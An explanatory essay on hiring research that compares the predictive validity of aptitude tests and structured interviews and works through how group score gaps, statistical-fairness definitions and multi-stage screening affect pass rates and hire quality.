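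Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, tried the 10% reduction on a newer set of GATB studies with about 38,000 people. The estimated standard deviation for applicants was only 6% larger than the one for employees. They also cite a reanalysis of the older studies that found less restriction than Hunter had, and with the same 10% reduction its *U* is about 1.16. Putting these values into the formula shows how much the choice matters if the validity is 0.31 without a correction:

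| Source of *U* | *U* | Corrected validity of aptitude tests |
|---|---|---|
| No range restriction | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Newer GATB studies | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| Reanalysis of the older GATB studies | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Hunter's original value | 1.49 | 0.44 |

Ones and Viswesvaran prefer another formula, designed for employers that did not select on the test alone. It gives much higher correlations. For technicians and skilled workers in the GATB studies, they report a correlation of 0.26 before corrections, 0.49 with the older formula and 0.66 with the one they prefer.

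The two sides also disagree about whether concurrent studies have less range restriction than predictive studies. If they do, their uncorrected correlations should be higher, but Ones and Viswesvaran cite several sources in which the correlations are about the same. Sackett and colleagues reply that the GATB studies cannot settle this, because the employers in them had not used the GATB for hiring. They point to a 1984 meta-analysis that separated studies by how employers had used the test. The average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers had ignored the scores, and 0.26 in predictive studies where employers had used them. That order fits their argument, though the differences are small enough to have other causes.

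Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, question the assumptions about how employers hire. They think a test could plausibly correlate very highly with whatever the employer used to select staff, and they cite studies as evidence that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), the reply from Sackett's group, accepts that such conditions exist but not that they are typical. Many of the original studies do not report how employers chose their staff, so it is hard for either side to prove its case.

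Kulikowski argues that employees would have a narrow range of ability even if no employer tested them, because people move towards jobs that suit their ability and employers select on education, which correlates with it. But this sorting probably narrows the applicant pool too. If mostly numerate people apply for accounting jobs, the whole workforce is the wrong comparison group, and using it to correct for range restriction overstates the test's validity. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, report that using national norms instead of recent local applicant data can lead to overestimated validity.

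Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, makes the opposite objection, calling the use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice". Sackett and colleagues answer that an employer needs to know how well a test works among its applicants, so correction is appropriate when the data support it.

For an employer choosing a test today, the studies from this century matter more than the GATB. Their uncorrected correlations average 0.16, and correcting for error in the performance ratings raises this to about 0.21. Even with Hunter's *U* of 1.49, the older formula raises the 0.21 only to about 0.30.

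Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the newer collection is biased, because researchers may have designed many of the studies to show that some new method adds to what aptitude tests predict. Sackett, who also worked on that meta-analysis, and his colleagues made a preliminary check by comparing studies that found such an addition, studies that tested for one without finding it, and studies that did not address the question. Validity did not differ between the three groups. Ones and Viswesvaran also find a decline in validity odd, because jobs are becoming more complex and tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues reply that jobs now also involve more teamwork, which aptitude tests probably predict less well.

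The critics continue to argue for using these tests in hiring and admissions, including in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, September 2025), whose co-authors include Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran. Still, the most defensible estimate of aptitude tests' validity for predicting supervisors' ratings of overall performance seems to be between about 0.2 and 0.35.

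### Why the average can mislead

An employer cannot judge its own structured interview by the average validity of 0.42, because the range in the first table is 0.18 to 0.66. If half of the applicants are qualified and the employer accepts half, 56% of those accepted would be qualified at the bottom of that range and 73% at the top. For aptitude tests, with a range of 0.13 to 0.49, the figures are 54% and 66%. A good aptitude test will therefore often predict job performance better than a mediocre structured interview.

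Interviews vary partly because employers mean different things by "structured". Huffcutt and Murphy report that as many as 18 features can add structure, and that interviews use six of them on average. Employers differ, for example, on whether interviewers may ask follow-up questions.

The wording of an interview question also affects what it measures. A candidate asked about "an occasion" when she dealt with an angry client may describe her typical performance or her best, and the two correlate only weakly. Asking candidates for an occasion when they were particularly effective would make their answers easier to compare.

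Job complexity can affect the two methods in opposite ways. Some forms of structured interview seem to work less well for highly complex jobs, whereas the uncorrected validity of aptitude tests in the GATB studies rose from 0.13 for unskilled jobs to 0.32 for professional and managerial ones.

Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer should compare the lower ends of the validity ranges as well as the averages. Their example is biodata, questionnaires about an applicant's past experience. When researchers score each answer by how well it predicts performance, biodata have an average validity of 0.38, slightly below that of structured interviews, but the lower end of their range is 0.26, compared with 0.18 for structured interviews.

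An employer can also measure validity among its own staff, but a small study gives only a rough estimate. With 100 employees, a correlation of 0.30 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2.

### Supervisor ratings as a measure of performance

The validities in the first table mostly describe how well a score predicts a supervisor's rating. The usual corrections account for random error in those ratings, but not for anything supervisors consistently misjudge or overlook.

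Hough and Oswald note that likability can raise both interview scores and performance ratings. Some of the 0.42 for structured interviews may therefore reflect interviewers and supervisors both responding to likability. Likability doesn't affect scores on an aptitude test marked by a program, so a comparison based on supervisors' ratings may favour interviews.

Supervisors' ratings may also miss some of the performance that aptitude tests predict. In the data Cucina and Hayes report, the ratings had an uncorrected correlation of only 0.20 with each of two other measures, performance in training and scores on simulated work tasks. Those two measures correlated 0.37 with each other. Reasoning tests predicted simulation scores with validities of 0.43 to 0.62, but predicted supervisors' ratings with validities of only 0.17 to 0.31.

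Cucina and Hayes found a similar gap in data that Hunter had published in 1983. Aptitude tests had a validity of 0.49 when predicting results on hands-on tests, in which an observer watches an employee carry out set tasks, and 0.27 when predicting supervisors' ratings. The gap was larger in a US Army research project, where general mental ability had a validity of 0.65 for general soldiering proficiency and 0.15 for ratings by supervisors and peers. However, the proficiency measure included knowledge tests, which probably favoured people who are good at tests.

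Sackett and colleagues agree that such outcomes can matter, but distinguish maximum performance from typical performance. A soldier who repairs a radio in front of an observer is probably trying hard. Typical performance, over several months, depends more on effort, so ability should explain less of it. Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests measure only maximum performance, because personality predicted the Army's proficiency scores about as well as it usually predicts job performance.

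Objective records also have problems. For supermarket cashiers, items processed per minute in one week correlated 0.80 with the same measure in another week, and a combined score for four weeks had a reliability of 0.95. Both figures are well above the reliability of supervisors' ratings, but speed is only part of a cashier's job.

On average, structured interviews predict supervisors' ratings of overall performance better than aptitude tests do. Aptitude tests could be the better predictor for an employer that mainly needs people with a technical skill, such as repairing radios.

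### Where aptitude tests still do best

Aptitude tests are especially good at predicting how well people learn. Cucina and Hayes report validities of 0.54 to 0.60 for number-based, verbal and logic-based tests in predicting training performance. Research in ten US Navy training schools, with 26,097 people, found a validity of 0.55. Sackett and colleagues agree that aptitude tests are the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training. These figures include corrections for range restriction, which Sackett and colleagues had not yet re-examined for training, so they may also fall. But the uncorrected correlations for the same three types of test were 0.41 to 0.46 with training performance, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 with supervisors' ratings.

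Some of the methods with higher validities, such as job knowledge tests and work samples, are also unsuitable for applicants without experience, such as school leavers who will learn the job after they start. A structured interview can avoid questions that require experience, but Sackett and colleagues could not tell from the research whether such interviews predict job performance as well as interviews for experienced applicants.

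Cost also affects the choice between tests and interviews. Kulikowski describes a manager at a small company who can buy a ready-made aptitude test but would have to spend time and money developing a good structured interview, since putting random questions in a fixed order would not be enough. A large employer could afford to develop the interview but not to hold one with every applicant, so it may have good practical reasons to give the test first, even if its interview is the better predictor. However, aptitude tests produce larger score gaps between Black and white applicants than structured interviews do.

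## How group differences in scores become unequal pass rates

In US data, white people score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black people on aptitude tests, 0.32 higher in unstructured interviews and 0.23 higher in structured interviews, according to Sackett and colleagues. The groups' scores overlap considerably. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, about 21% of Black applicants score above the white average on an aptitude test. How unequal the pass rates are depends on the size of the gap and where the employer sets its cut-off.

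### Gaps by type of screen

Aptitude tests are not the only screens with large gaps. Sackett and colleagues report gaps of 0.67 for work samples, 0.54 for job knowledge tests and 0.52 for assessment centres, but only 0.10 for integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and reliability. Much of the variation seems to depend on how heavily a method relies on reasoning. Dahlke and Sackett (2017), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive-Ability Saturation and Subgroup Mean Differences*, found that the more strongly a method's scores correlate with cognitive ability, the larger its gap tends to be. This relationship had a correlation of 0.84 for Black–white gaps and 0.95 for Hispanic–white gaps. An employer that replaces its aptitude test with an interview full of logic puzzles may therefore keep much of the gap.

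The averages come from studies of applicants, current employees or a mixture of the two, and the figure for job knowledge tests comes from employees only. Gaps among employees tend to be smaller than gaps among applicants, because the employer has already turned away many low scorers. Bobko and Roth (2013), in *Reviewing, Categorizing, and Analyzing the Literature on Black-White Mean Differences*, concluded that gaps for several methods, including assessment centres, can be much larger than researchers had thought.

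Interview gaps have the same problem. The figures of 0.23 and 0.32 match those in a 1998 meta-analysis of 31 studies, summarised in *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014). Roth, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2002) argue in *Corrections for Range Restriction in Structured Interview Ethnic Group Differences* that interview studies often ignored range restriction and so underestimated the gap among all applicants. After correcting for it, they found ethnic gaps of 0.36 and 0.56 for two forms of an interview about past behaviour.

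An earlier test can hide part of the gap in interview scores. Suppose the gap among all applicants is 0.79 on the test and 0.36 in the interview, and the two scores correlate 0.30 within each group. The employer interviews everyone who scores above the white average on the test. On average, the Black applicants who pass are further above their own group's test average than the white applicants who pass. Because the two scores are correlated, their interview scores are also further above their group's average. The interview gap among the people interviewed is therefore only about 0.20.

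Most employers do some screening before the interview. Campion, Campion and Strah (2025), in *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores*, studied about 1,800 candidates for professional jobs at a US government organisation. The organisation had rejected people with weak applications before giving all the remaining candidates both an aptitude test and a structured interview. Campion and colleagues think this early screening probably reduced the variation in scores, though the scores still varied a good deal.

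Newer studies of structured interviews find almost no gap. Levashina and colleagues calculated an average racial gap of 0.20 in studies before 1996 and −0.01 in five later studies with about 121,000 people. *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* also reports no association between race or sex and ratings among nearly 20,000 applicants for a managerial post. The gap may have shrunk because interviewers in the older studies more often waited until the end of the interview to give their ratings. But Levashina and colleagues warn that they had few studies, and three large ones supplied nearly all of the people in the newer group.

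An employer that interviews only people who have passed a test can therefore expect a small gap at the interview, and possibly none if the interview is highly structured. If it interviews everyone, the gap may be larger than 0.23.

### Sex, age, disability and language

Researchers have compared Black and white applicants far more often than other groups. By 2017, they had published average score differences between Black and white applicants for 38 selection methods, and between Hispanic and white applicants for 18. In the 1998 meta-analysis, the Hispanic–white gap in interview scores was 0.26.

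For structured interviews, Levashina and colleagues found a gap of 0.14 in favour of men in older studies and 0.03 in favour of women in newer ones, but neither differs clearly from zero. Sex differences on aptitude tests depend on the questions, since men do better on average at some spatial tasks and women at some verbal ones. Testing conditions may also matter. In the study by Campion and colleagues, after adjusting for the job, women scored slightly higher on the aptitude test at home under live supervision than on site, while men scored about the same in both settings.

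Age differences also vary with the type of question. Average performance on timed, unfamiliar reasoning problems declines from early adulthood, but vocabulary does not decline until much later. A timed test of shape puzzles will therefore tend to favour younger applicants more than a vocabulary test would.

The evidence on disability is weak. Levashina and colleagues found three studies of structured interviews, with 431 participants in total, in which applicants with disabilities received ratings 0.14 standard deviations higher than other applicants. That difference could easily be due to chance. All three were laboratory studies, and in most such research students watch recordings of actors playing disabled applicants. An employer can learn little from these results about its own interviews, and nothing about how a time limit affects a dyslexic applicant's test score.

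Non-native speakers can have a disadvantage unrelated to their reasoning ability. Suppose native and non-native speakers reason equally well, but long questions and a tight time limit lower the non-native speakers' scores by 3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. If half of the native speakers pass, only 38% of the non-native speakers do, an impact ratio of 0.76. If the job involves little fast reading, those lost points are almost entirely measurement error.

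### From a score gap to an impact ratio

If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the cut-off and the standardized gap are enough to calculate the impact ratio:

impact ratio = Φ(−*c* − *d*) / Φ(−*c*)

Here *c* is the distance from the higher-scoring group's average up to the cut-off, in standard deviations, and *d* is the gap. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, *c* is 0. With a gap of 0.79, the other group's pass rate is Φ(−0.79), or 21.5%, so the impact ratio is 21.5 / 50, or 0.43.

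| Gap (*d*) | 80% of higher-scoring group pass | 50% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (aptitude test) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.56 (interview, higher corrected estimate) | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.36 (interview, lower corrected estimate) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.32 (unstructured interview) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.23 (structured interview) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre. At a high cut-off, even a small gap can therefore produce very unequal pass rates. The impact ratio drops below 0.80 at a gap of about 0.25 when half of the higher-scoring group passes, but at a gap of just over 0.12 when only 10% of that group passes.

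When the cut-off is low, comparing pass rates can make the outcome look more equal than comparing rejection rates does. With a gap of 0.79 standard deviations and an 80% pass rate in the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is 0.65, but the employer rejects 48% of the lower-scoring group, more than twice the 20% it rejects in the higher-scoring group.

Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people apply, and 400 of the white applicants pass each screen. With the score gap on the aptitude test, 43 Black applicants pass, so the Black share falls from 20% of applicants to about 10% of those who pass. With the smaller gap on the structured interview, 82 Black applicants pass, and they make up 17% of those who pass. These figures assume each screen is used alone, and using both can produce a different ratio.

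### Where a gap comes from

The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the gap, but the cause matters for deciding whether a screen is biased. One possible cause is unequal opportunity to learn. Aptitude tests measure developed ability, so an adult who went to a poor school may score lower because nobody taught her some of what the test requires. Her score may accurately measure her current skills, even if the reason for it is unfair, but it may also underestimate what she could learn with good training.

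The questions can also favour one group for reasons unrelated to the job. An arithmetic problem about baseball averages is easier for someone who knows baseball. To find such questions, test publishers compare people from different groups who have the same ability. If one group still does worse on a question, the question shows "differential item functioning". Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, point out that the best available measure of that ability is often the score on the same test. The method can therefore find a few unusual questions, but it can't detect a disadvantage that is the same on every question, because that lowers the group's total scores too.

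Prejudice can lower the scores people give. HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024) reports an experiment in which economists submitted job applications and compared how employers responded to applicants they would assume to be white or Black. A 9.5% difference is an impact ratio of about 0.91, which is above the usual warning line of 0.80, so an employer could discriminate by race and still pass a simple check of its pass rates. Conversely, a test marked by a program can have an impact ratio of 0.43 even without prejudice in the marking.

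Structuring an interview limits the effect of interviewers' prejudice, but the scoring has to be structured as well as the questions. In one experiment that Levashina and colleagues describe, asking set questions reduced the bias against overweight applicants, and adding set scoring rules eliminated it.

### When scores are noisier for one group

Scores can also contain more random error for one group than for another. An interviewer who struggles with an unfamiliar accent may understand an answer one day and miss its point the next. Such errors don't necessarily lower the group's average, but they still harm its most able members.

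Suppose true scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The reliability of the scores is 0.90 for group A and 0.60 for group B, and the employer wants people with true scores of at least 60. It can accept everyone whose observed score is 60 or more, or it can first estimate each applicant's true score by moving the observed score towards the average, with a larger adjustment for less reliable scores.

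| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on observed scores: pass rate | 17% | 22% |
| Cut-off on observed scores: chance of rejection with a true score of 65 | 7% | 27% |
| Cut-off on estimated true scores: pass rate | 15% | 10% |
| Cut-off on estimated true scores: chance of rejection with a true score of 65 | 12% | 58% |

With a cut-off on observed scores, group B has the higher pass rate because the extra noise in its scores pushes more of its average members above the cut-off. Comparing pass rates would not reveal that a group B applicant with a true score of 65 is about four times as likely to fail as an equally able applicant from group A.

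Estimating true scores makes the employer's predictions more accurate, but it disadvantages able members of group B. Two applicants who both score 62 have estimated true scores of 60.8 in group A and 57.2 in group B, so only the applicant from group A passes. Applicants need an observed score of about 61 to pass if they are in group A and about 67 if they are in group B. The impact ratio is 0.67 even though the groups have identical ability.

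Economists call this statistical discrimination, meaning that an employer treats people differently by group because group membership helps it predict performance. Edmund Phelps set out the basic model in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain examined it further in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977), observing that less reliable scores do not by themselves lower a group's average estimate. The adjustment helps the group's weak applicants and hurts its strong ones. If the employer in the example accepted everyone with an estimated true score above 40, group B would have the higher pass rate, 90% compared with 85%. Group B is at a disadvantage when the cut-off is above the average, as it usually is for a desirable job.

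Few recruiters use the formula, but a recruiter who has learned to distrust good interviews by candidates from a certain group does much the same thing informally. She may also be wrong about how unreliable those interviews are.

### Cleary's test for bias

In the 1960s the psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed a way to check whether a test is biased, which psychologists now call a test of differential prediction. It compares people's later performance with the performance their scores predicted. A test is biased against a group if a single prediction line for everyone consistently underestimates how well the group's members perform. Researchers usually fit an equation like this:

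predicted performance = *a* + *b* × score + *g* × group + *h* × (score × group)

"Group" is 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other. If *g* and *h* are both zero, the same line fits both groups and the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. If only *g* differs from zero, the lines are parallel, and people with the same score perform differently on average depending on their group. If *h* differs from zero, the line is steeper for one group, so the same difference in scores predicts a larger difference in performance in that group.

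Cleary compared students' scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, with their grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that larger studies later found the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Similarly, research on employment tests has generally found that a common line either predicts Black employees' performance about correctly or overestimates it. By Cleary's definition, most of these tests are not biased against Black applicants, despite the large gap in scores.

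That conclusion depends on the measure of performance. Robert Thorndike, another psychologist, objected that participants in the early debate treated this measure as "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". If supervisors give Black employees lower ratings than their work deserves, the test will seem to overestimate those employees' performance, and analysts who rely on the ratings will mistake the supervisors' prejudice for evidence that the test is fair.

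Random error in the test can also produce overprediction. Suppose the test has no systematic error, and performance depends only on true ability, in the same way for everyone. The group averages are 50 and 42.1, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 10, and the reliability is 0.80 in both groups. If one person from each group scores 50, the best estimate of the true score is 50 for the first and 42.1 + 0.80 × 7.9, or 48.4, for the second. A single prediction line for both groups would therefore slightly overpredict the performance of the lower-scoring group. Some of the overprediction in real data may arise this way.

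Comparing a test's validity in two groups of employees can also mislead. Suppose the validity is 0.31 in both groups of applicants, and the employer hires everyone who scores above the higher-scoring group's average. Only the upper tail of the other group passes, and scores there are closer together. If the group averages differ by 0.79 standard deviations, the validity measured among those hired would be about 0.19 in the higher-scoring group and 0.15 in the other. The test would seem less valid for the lower-scoring group, though selection caused the whole difference.

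Many employers also have too few staff for the analysis. With 160 employees in one group and 40 in the other, the margin of error for the difference between the two lines is about a third of a standard deviation in performance, so a company of that size could easily miss a real bias.

### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Cleary's definition concerns the accuracy of predictions. Other researchers thought fairness should depend on who passes. In the early 1970s, Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people who pass to people who are qualified should be the same in each group. Nancy Cole proposed that qualified people should have the same chance of passing in every group. Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, a rule under which the share of passing applicants who are qualified would be the same in each group.

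Computer scientists later arrived at several of the same ideas. Hutchinson and Mitchell match Cole's rule to what machine-learning researchers now call equality of opportunity, and Linn's to predictive parity. Equalized odds keeps Cole's rule and also requires that unqualified people have the same chance of passing in each group. Demographic parity requires equal pass rates, even if a larger share of one group is qualified.

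The averages from Sackett and colleagues show how far apart these rules can be. Suppose the gap on an aptitude test is 0.79, its validity is 0.31 within each group, and one prediction line fits everyone, so the test passes Cleary's check. The gap in performance is then 0.31 × 0.79, or about 0.24. Call applicants qualified if they would perform above the higher-scoring group's average, and set the cut-off at that group's average score. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are:

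| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 403 |
| Pass | 500 | 215 |
| Qualified and pass | 300 | 123 |
| Share of those who pass who are qualified | 60% | 57% |
| Share of qualified people who pass | 60% | 30% |
| Share of unqualified people who pass | 40% | 15% |

A qualified applicant from the lower-scoring group is half as likely to pass as a qualified applicant from the other group. An employer looking only at the people it accepted would see little sign of this, since 60% of those from one group and 57% of those from the other are qualified. The test doesn't measure most of what makes people good at the job, and the gap in test scores is much larger than the gap in performance, so even among qualified people the two groups' average test scores differ by about 0.74 standard deviations.

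The employer could satisfy a different rule by giving the lower-scoring group its own cut-off. US law forbids employers to set cut-offs by race, so the next table serves only to compare the definitions. The higher-scoring group averages 50 and keeps its cut-off of 50.

| Rule | Cut-off for lower-scoring group | Pass rate | Those who pass who are qualified | Qualified people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
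| Linn | 52.8 | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 50.0 | 21% | 57% | 30% |
| Thorndike | 44.5 | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| Cole | 42.6 | 48% | 50% | 60% |
| Equal pass rates | 42.1 | 50% | 50% | 62% |

Linn's rule would raise the cut-off for the group that already has the lower pass rate, while Cole's would lower it by more than 7 points. In this example, Cole's cut-off also nearly satisfies equalized odds, because about 40% of unqualified people in each group would pass.

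In 1971, Richard Darlington compared several of these definitions by working out how strongly each allows test scores to be related to group membership. With a performance gap of 0.24 and a validity of 0.31, Cleary's definition allows a test gap of 0.79 and Thorndike's allows 0.24. A third definition, which requires equally good performers to have the same average test score in both groups, allows only about 0.08. Oddly, Cleary's definition allows a larger gap the worse the test predicts performance. With a validity of 0.23, it would allow a gap of about 1.06. Darlington proved that these three definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or the groups do not differ in performance.

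Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976, partly because researchers could not use statistics to settle which one to use. Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them openly. In the example, replacing a common cut-off with Cole's rule would pass 119 more qualified people and about 146 more unqualified people per 1,000 applicants from the lower-scoring group. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is for the employer and the applicants, and on how much weight people give to equal chances for the qualified.

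## What changes when applicants must pass a test and an interview separately

An applicant who has to pass both a test and an interview can be rejected at either stage. The second screen catches some of the unsuitable people the first let through, but it also rejects some suitable ones. How well this works depends largely on how closely the two sets of scores are correlated.

### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

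Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, analyse a model of repeated screening. Every applicant is either skilled or unskilled, every screen produces a pass or a fail, and each result has the same chance of being wrong. The errors are independent, so a skilled applicant who wrongly fails the test is no more likely than any other skilled applicant to wrongly fail the interview.

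Suppose half of the applicants are skilled and each screen errs one time in three. One screen then passes two thirds of the skilled applicants and one third of the unskilled, so skilled people outnumber unskilled people by two to one among those who pass. Each further screen doubles that ratio, to four to one after two screens and eight to one after three, but also removes a third of the remaining skilled applicants.

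| Rule | Skilled applicants rejected | Unskilled share of those accepted | Accepted per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one screen | 33% | 33% | 500 |
| Pass two of two | 56% | 20% | 278 |
| Pass three of three | 70% | 11% | 167 |
| Pass at least two of three | 26% | 26% | 500 |

Adding a second screen removes 111 false acceptances per 1,000 applicants and adds 111 false rejections, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. The second screen still helps an employer that has only 278 places. If the employer filled them at random from the 500 people who passed one screen, it would hire about 185 skilled people, compared with 222 using both screens.

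The rule in the last row, which requires applicants to pass at least two of three screens, makes the fewest mistakes of the four. Cohen and colleagues prove that a majority rule minimises the total number of mistakes when half of the applicants are skilled and both kinds of mistake count equally. An employer concerned mainly with bad hires would choose a different rule. If it can give up to 18 tests per hire and every applicant takes the same number, requiring three passes out of three gives the smallest share of unskilled hires.

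An employer that adds an interview but keeps its old test cut-off becomes much stricter, perhaps without meaning to. *Comparison of optimal cutoff points for single and multiple tests in personnel* recommends choosing the cut-offs together with the rule for combining the results, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

### Overlap between test and interview scores

Real screens are less accurate than those in the model, and their errors are correlated. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, put the correlation between aptitude tests and structured interviews at 0.24, based on earlier meta-analyses. If the two scores had only job performance in common, with validities of 0.31 and 0.42, they would correlate at about 0.13 (0.31 × 0.42). The rest must come from something else, such as verbal fluency,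 which can raise both scores even in a job that hardly needs it.

The next table shows how overlap changes the results for 1,000 applicants. Half of them are qualified, each cut-off is at the average score, and all scores follow bell curves.

| Screens | Accepted | Qualified and accepted | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 500 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Interview alone | 500 | 319 | 181 | 181 |
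| Both, correlation 0 | 250 | 185 | 65 | 315 |
| Both, correlation 0.24 | 289 | 204 | 85 | 296 |
| Both, correlation 0.50 | 333 | 226 | 107 | 274 |

With a correlation of 0.24, 71% of the people who pass both screens are qualified, compared with 60% for the test alone, but the employer rejects 59% of qualified applicants. A higher correlation reduces these false rejections, because people who pass the test are more likely to pass the interview too. That includes unqualified people, so the interview becomes less useful as a check on the test.

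Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, make a similar point with a model in which an algorithm shortlists applicants and a manager hires from the shortlist. If each screen's accuracy is fixed, the average quality of the people hired falls as the correlation between the screens rises, at least until the correlation becomes very high. An employer choosing between two equally valid tests should therefore prefer the one that agrees less with its interviewers. Many employers would probably choose the other test, because agreement with the interviewers looks like evidence that a test works.

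Parasurama and Ipeirotis also estimated the correlation in nearly 800,000 applications to eight US technology companies, where the first screen was a résumé review, not a test. It averaged 0.43 and was higher in finance (0.49) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35). The companies recorded only who passed, so they trained two models to predict the decisions from résumés and job descriptions, then compared the models' scores. The figures may be too high because this comparison leaves out anything a manager learned only by talking to the applicant.

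### Separate screens against a composite score

With separate screens, an applicant who scores 49 on a test with a cut-off of 50 is rejected, as Amira was in the earlier example, even if she would have scored 70 in the interview. Both scales have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so her test score is barely below average and her interview score would be in the top 3%. Someone who scores 51 on each is accepted.

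With validities of 0.31 and 0.42 and a correlation of 0.24, the most accurate way to combine the scores is:

predicted performance = 0.22 × test score + 0.37 × interview score

The formula predicts that the rejected applicant would perform 0.71 standard deviations above average and the accepted one 0.06. The rejected applicant has about a 79% chance of performing above average, and the accepted one about 53%. A two-point difference on the test, well within its random error, outweighed a 19-point difference in the interview.

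Such cases are too uncommon to make separate screens far worse than a composite score. In the last table, 289 people passed both screens, and 204 of them were qualified. If the employer instead interviewed all 1,000 applicants and hired the 289 with the best composite scores, about 210 would be qualified. Their average performance would be 0.56 standard deviations above the applicants' average, instead of 0.50. If the employer ignored the test, interviewed everyone and hired the 289 best interviewees, the average would also be about 0.50. Using the test as a separate screen therefore does little to improve the hires in this example. Its main benefit is that the employer holds 500 interviews instead of 1,000.

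Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, simulated applicants under various conditions to examine this trade-off between accuracy and cost. Separate screens were cheaper to run, but composite scores produced better-performing hires and, in most conditions, higher overall value after subtracting the cost of assessment.

Whether the extra interviews pay off depends on how much good performance is worth to the employer. If an interview costs $900, the 500 extra interviews in the example cost $450,000. The improvement of about 0.05 standard deviations per hire, spread over 289 hires, covers that cost within a year only if one standard deviation of performance is worth more than about $29,000 a year. If it is worth $20,000, the extra interviews would pay off in the second year, provided most of the hires stayed.

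personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a tutorial for a statistics package, works through a case in which separate screens come out ahead. An employer hires 100 of 500 applicants. Giving everyone four assessments costs $500,000, while interviewing only the best quarter after three cheap assessments costs $162,500. Average performance is 0.586 with the composite and 0.570 with separate screens. If a standard deviation is worth $60,000, separate screens are better by about $237,000 in the first year.

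That figure is too unstable to rely on. The tutorial simulated only 5,000 applicants for the separate screens, so its estimate of 0.570 has a margin of error of about 0.06, several times the difference between the two designs. In a later run with the same costs and value of performance but fewer simulated applicants, the composite came out $429,000 ahead.

Separate cut-offs make more sense when strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. De Corte and colleagues give the example of a job that requires lifting 35 pounds, where a good interview cannot make up for being unable to lift the weight. Aptitude tests seldom have such a natural threshold, because job performance usually rises gradually with the score.

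An employer can also give the test first, interview those who pass, and then choose among them on a composite of both scores. This costs almost nothing extra, since the employer already has the test scores, and De Corte and colleagues note that it raises the average performance of the people hired. It does not help the applicant who scored 49 and failed the test. *Multi-stage selection strategies* (1996) compared 14 selection rules, including composites, separate screens and mixtures of the two, and concluded that none was best in general. The ranking changed with the share of applicants who passed each step and with how much the employer valued performance relative to minority hiring. The relative value of those two goals also affects how an employer should weight the scores.

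### Which screen should come first

If both cut-offs are fixed scores and nobody drops out, the order of the screens doesn't affect who gets the job, because the same people pass both. The order changes only the cost, which is usually lower when the cheaper screen comes first.

The order of the two screens matters when the employer passes a fixed share of people at each stage, e.g., the best 45% of applicants and then the best 45% of those who remain. People who did well on the first screen tend to do well on the second, so the employer must set a higher cut-off on the second to reject the same share. The second screen therefore influences the final result more than its pass rate suggests.

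De Corte and colleagues calculated the consequences for 1,000 applicants, 80% of them white and 20% Black, competing for about 200 places. The test and the interview each had a validity of 0.30. The test cost $35 per person and the interview $100.

| Pass rates, first and second screen | Order | Average performance | Black–white impact ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45% | Test, interview | 0.525 | 0.31 | $79,700 |
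| 45%, 45% | Interview, test | 0.528 | 0.27 | $115,700 |
| 50%, 40% | Test, interview | 0.520 | 0.34 | $85,000 |
| 50%, 40% | Interview, test | 0.526 | 0.25 | $117,500 |
| 33%, 67% | Test, interview | 0.527 | 0.25 | $68,300 |
| 33%, 67% | Interview, test | 0.521 | 0.33 | $111,700 |

The order of the two screens hardly changes average performance, but it has more effect on the impact ratio. When the screens are equally strict, giving the test first leads to a higher impact ratio. Many employers would expect the opposite, because the test has the larger score gap and affects fewer people when it comes last. Among applicants who have already passed the test, the Black–white gap in interview scores shrinks from 0.23 to about 0.06. Holding the interview first shrinks the gap in test scores only from 1.00 to 0.96, so the test still lowers the impact ratio by nearly as much at the second stage as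 it would at the first.

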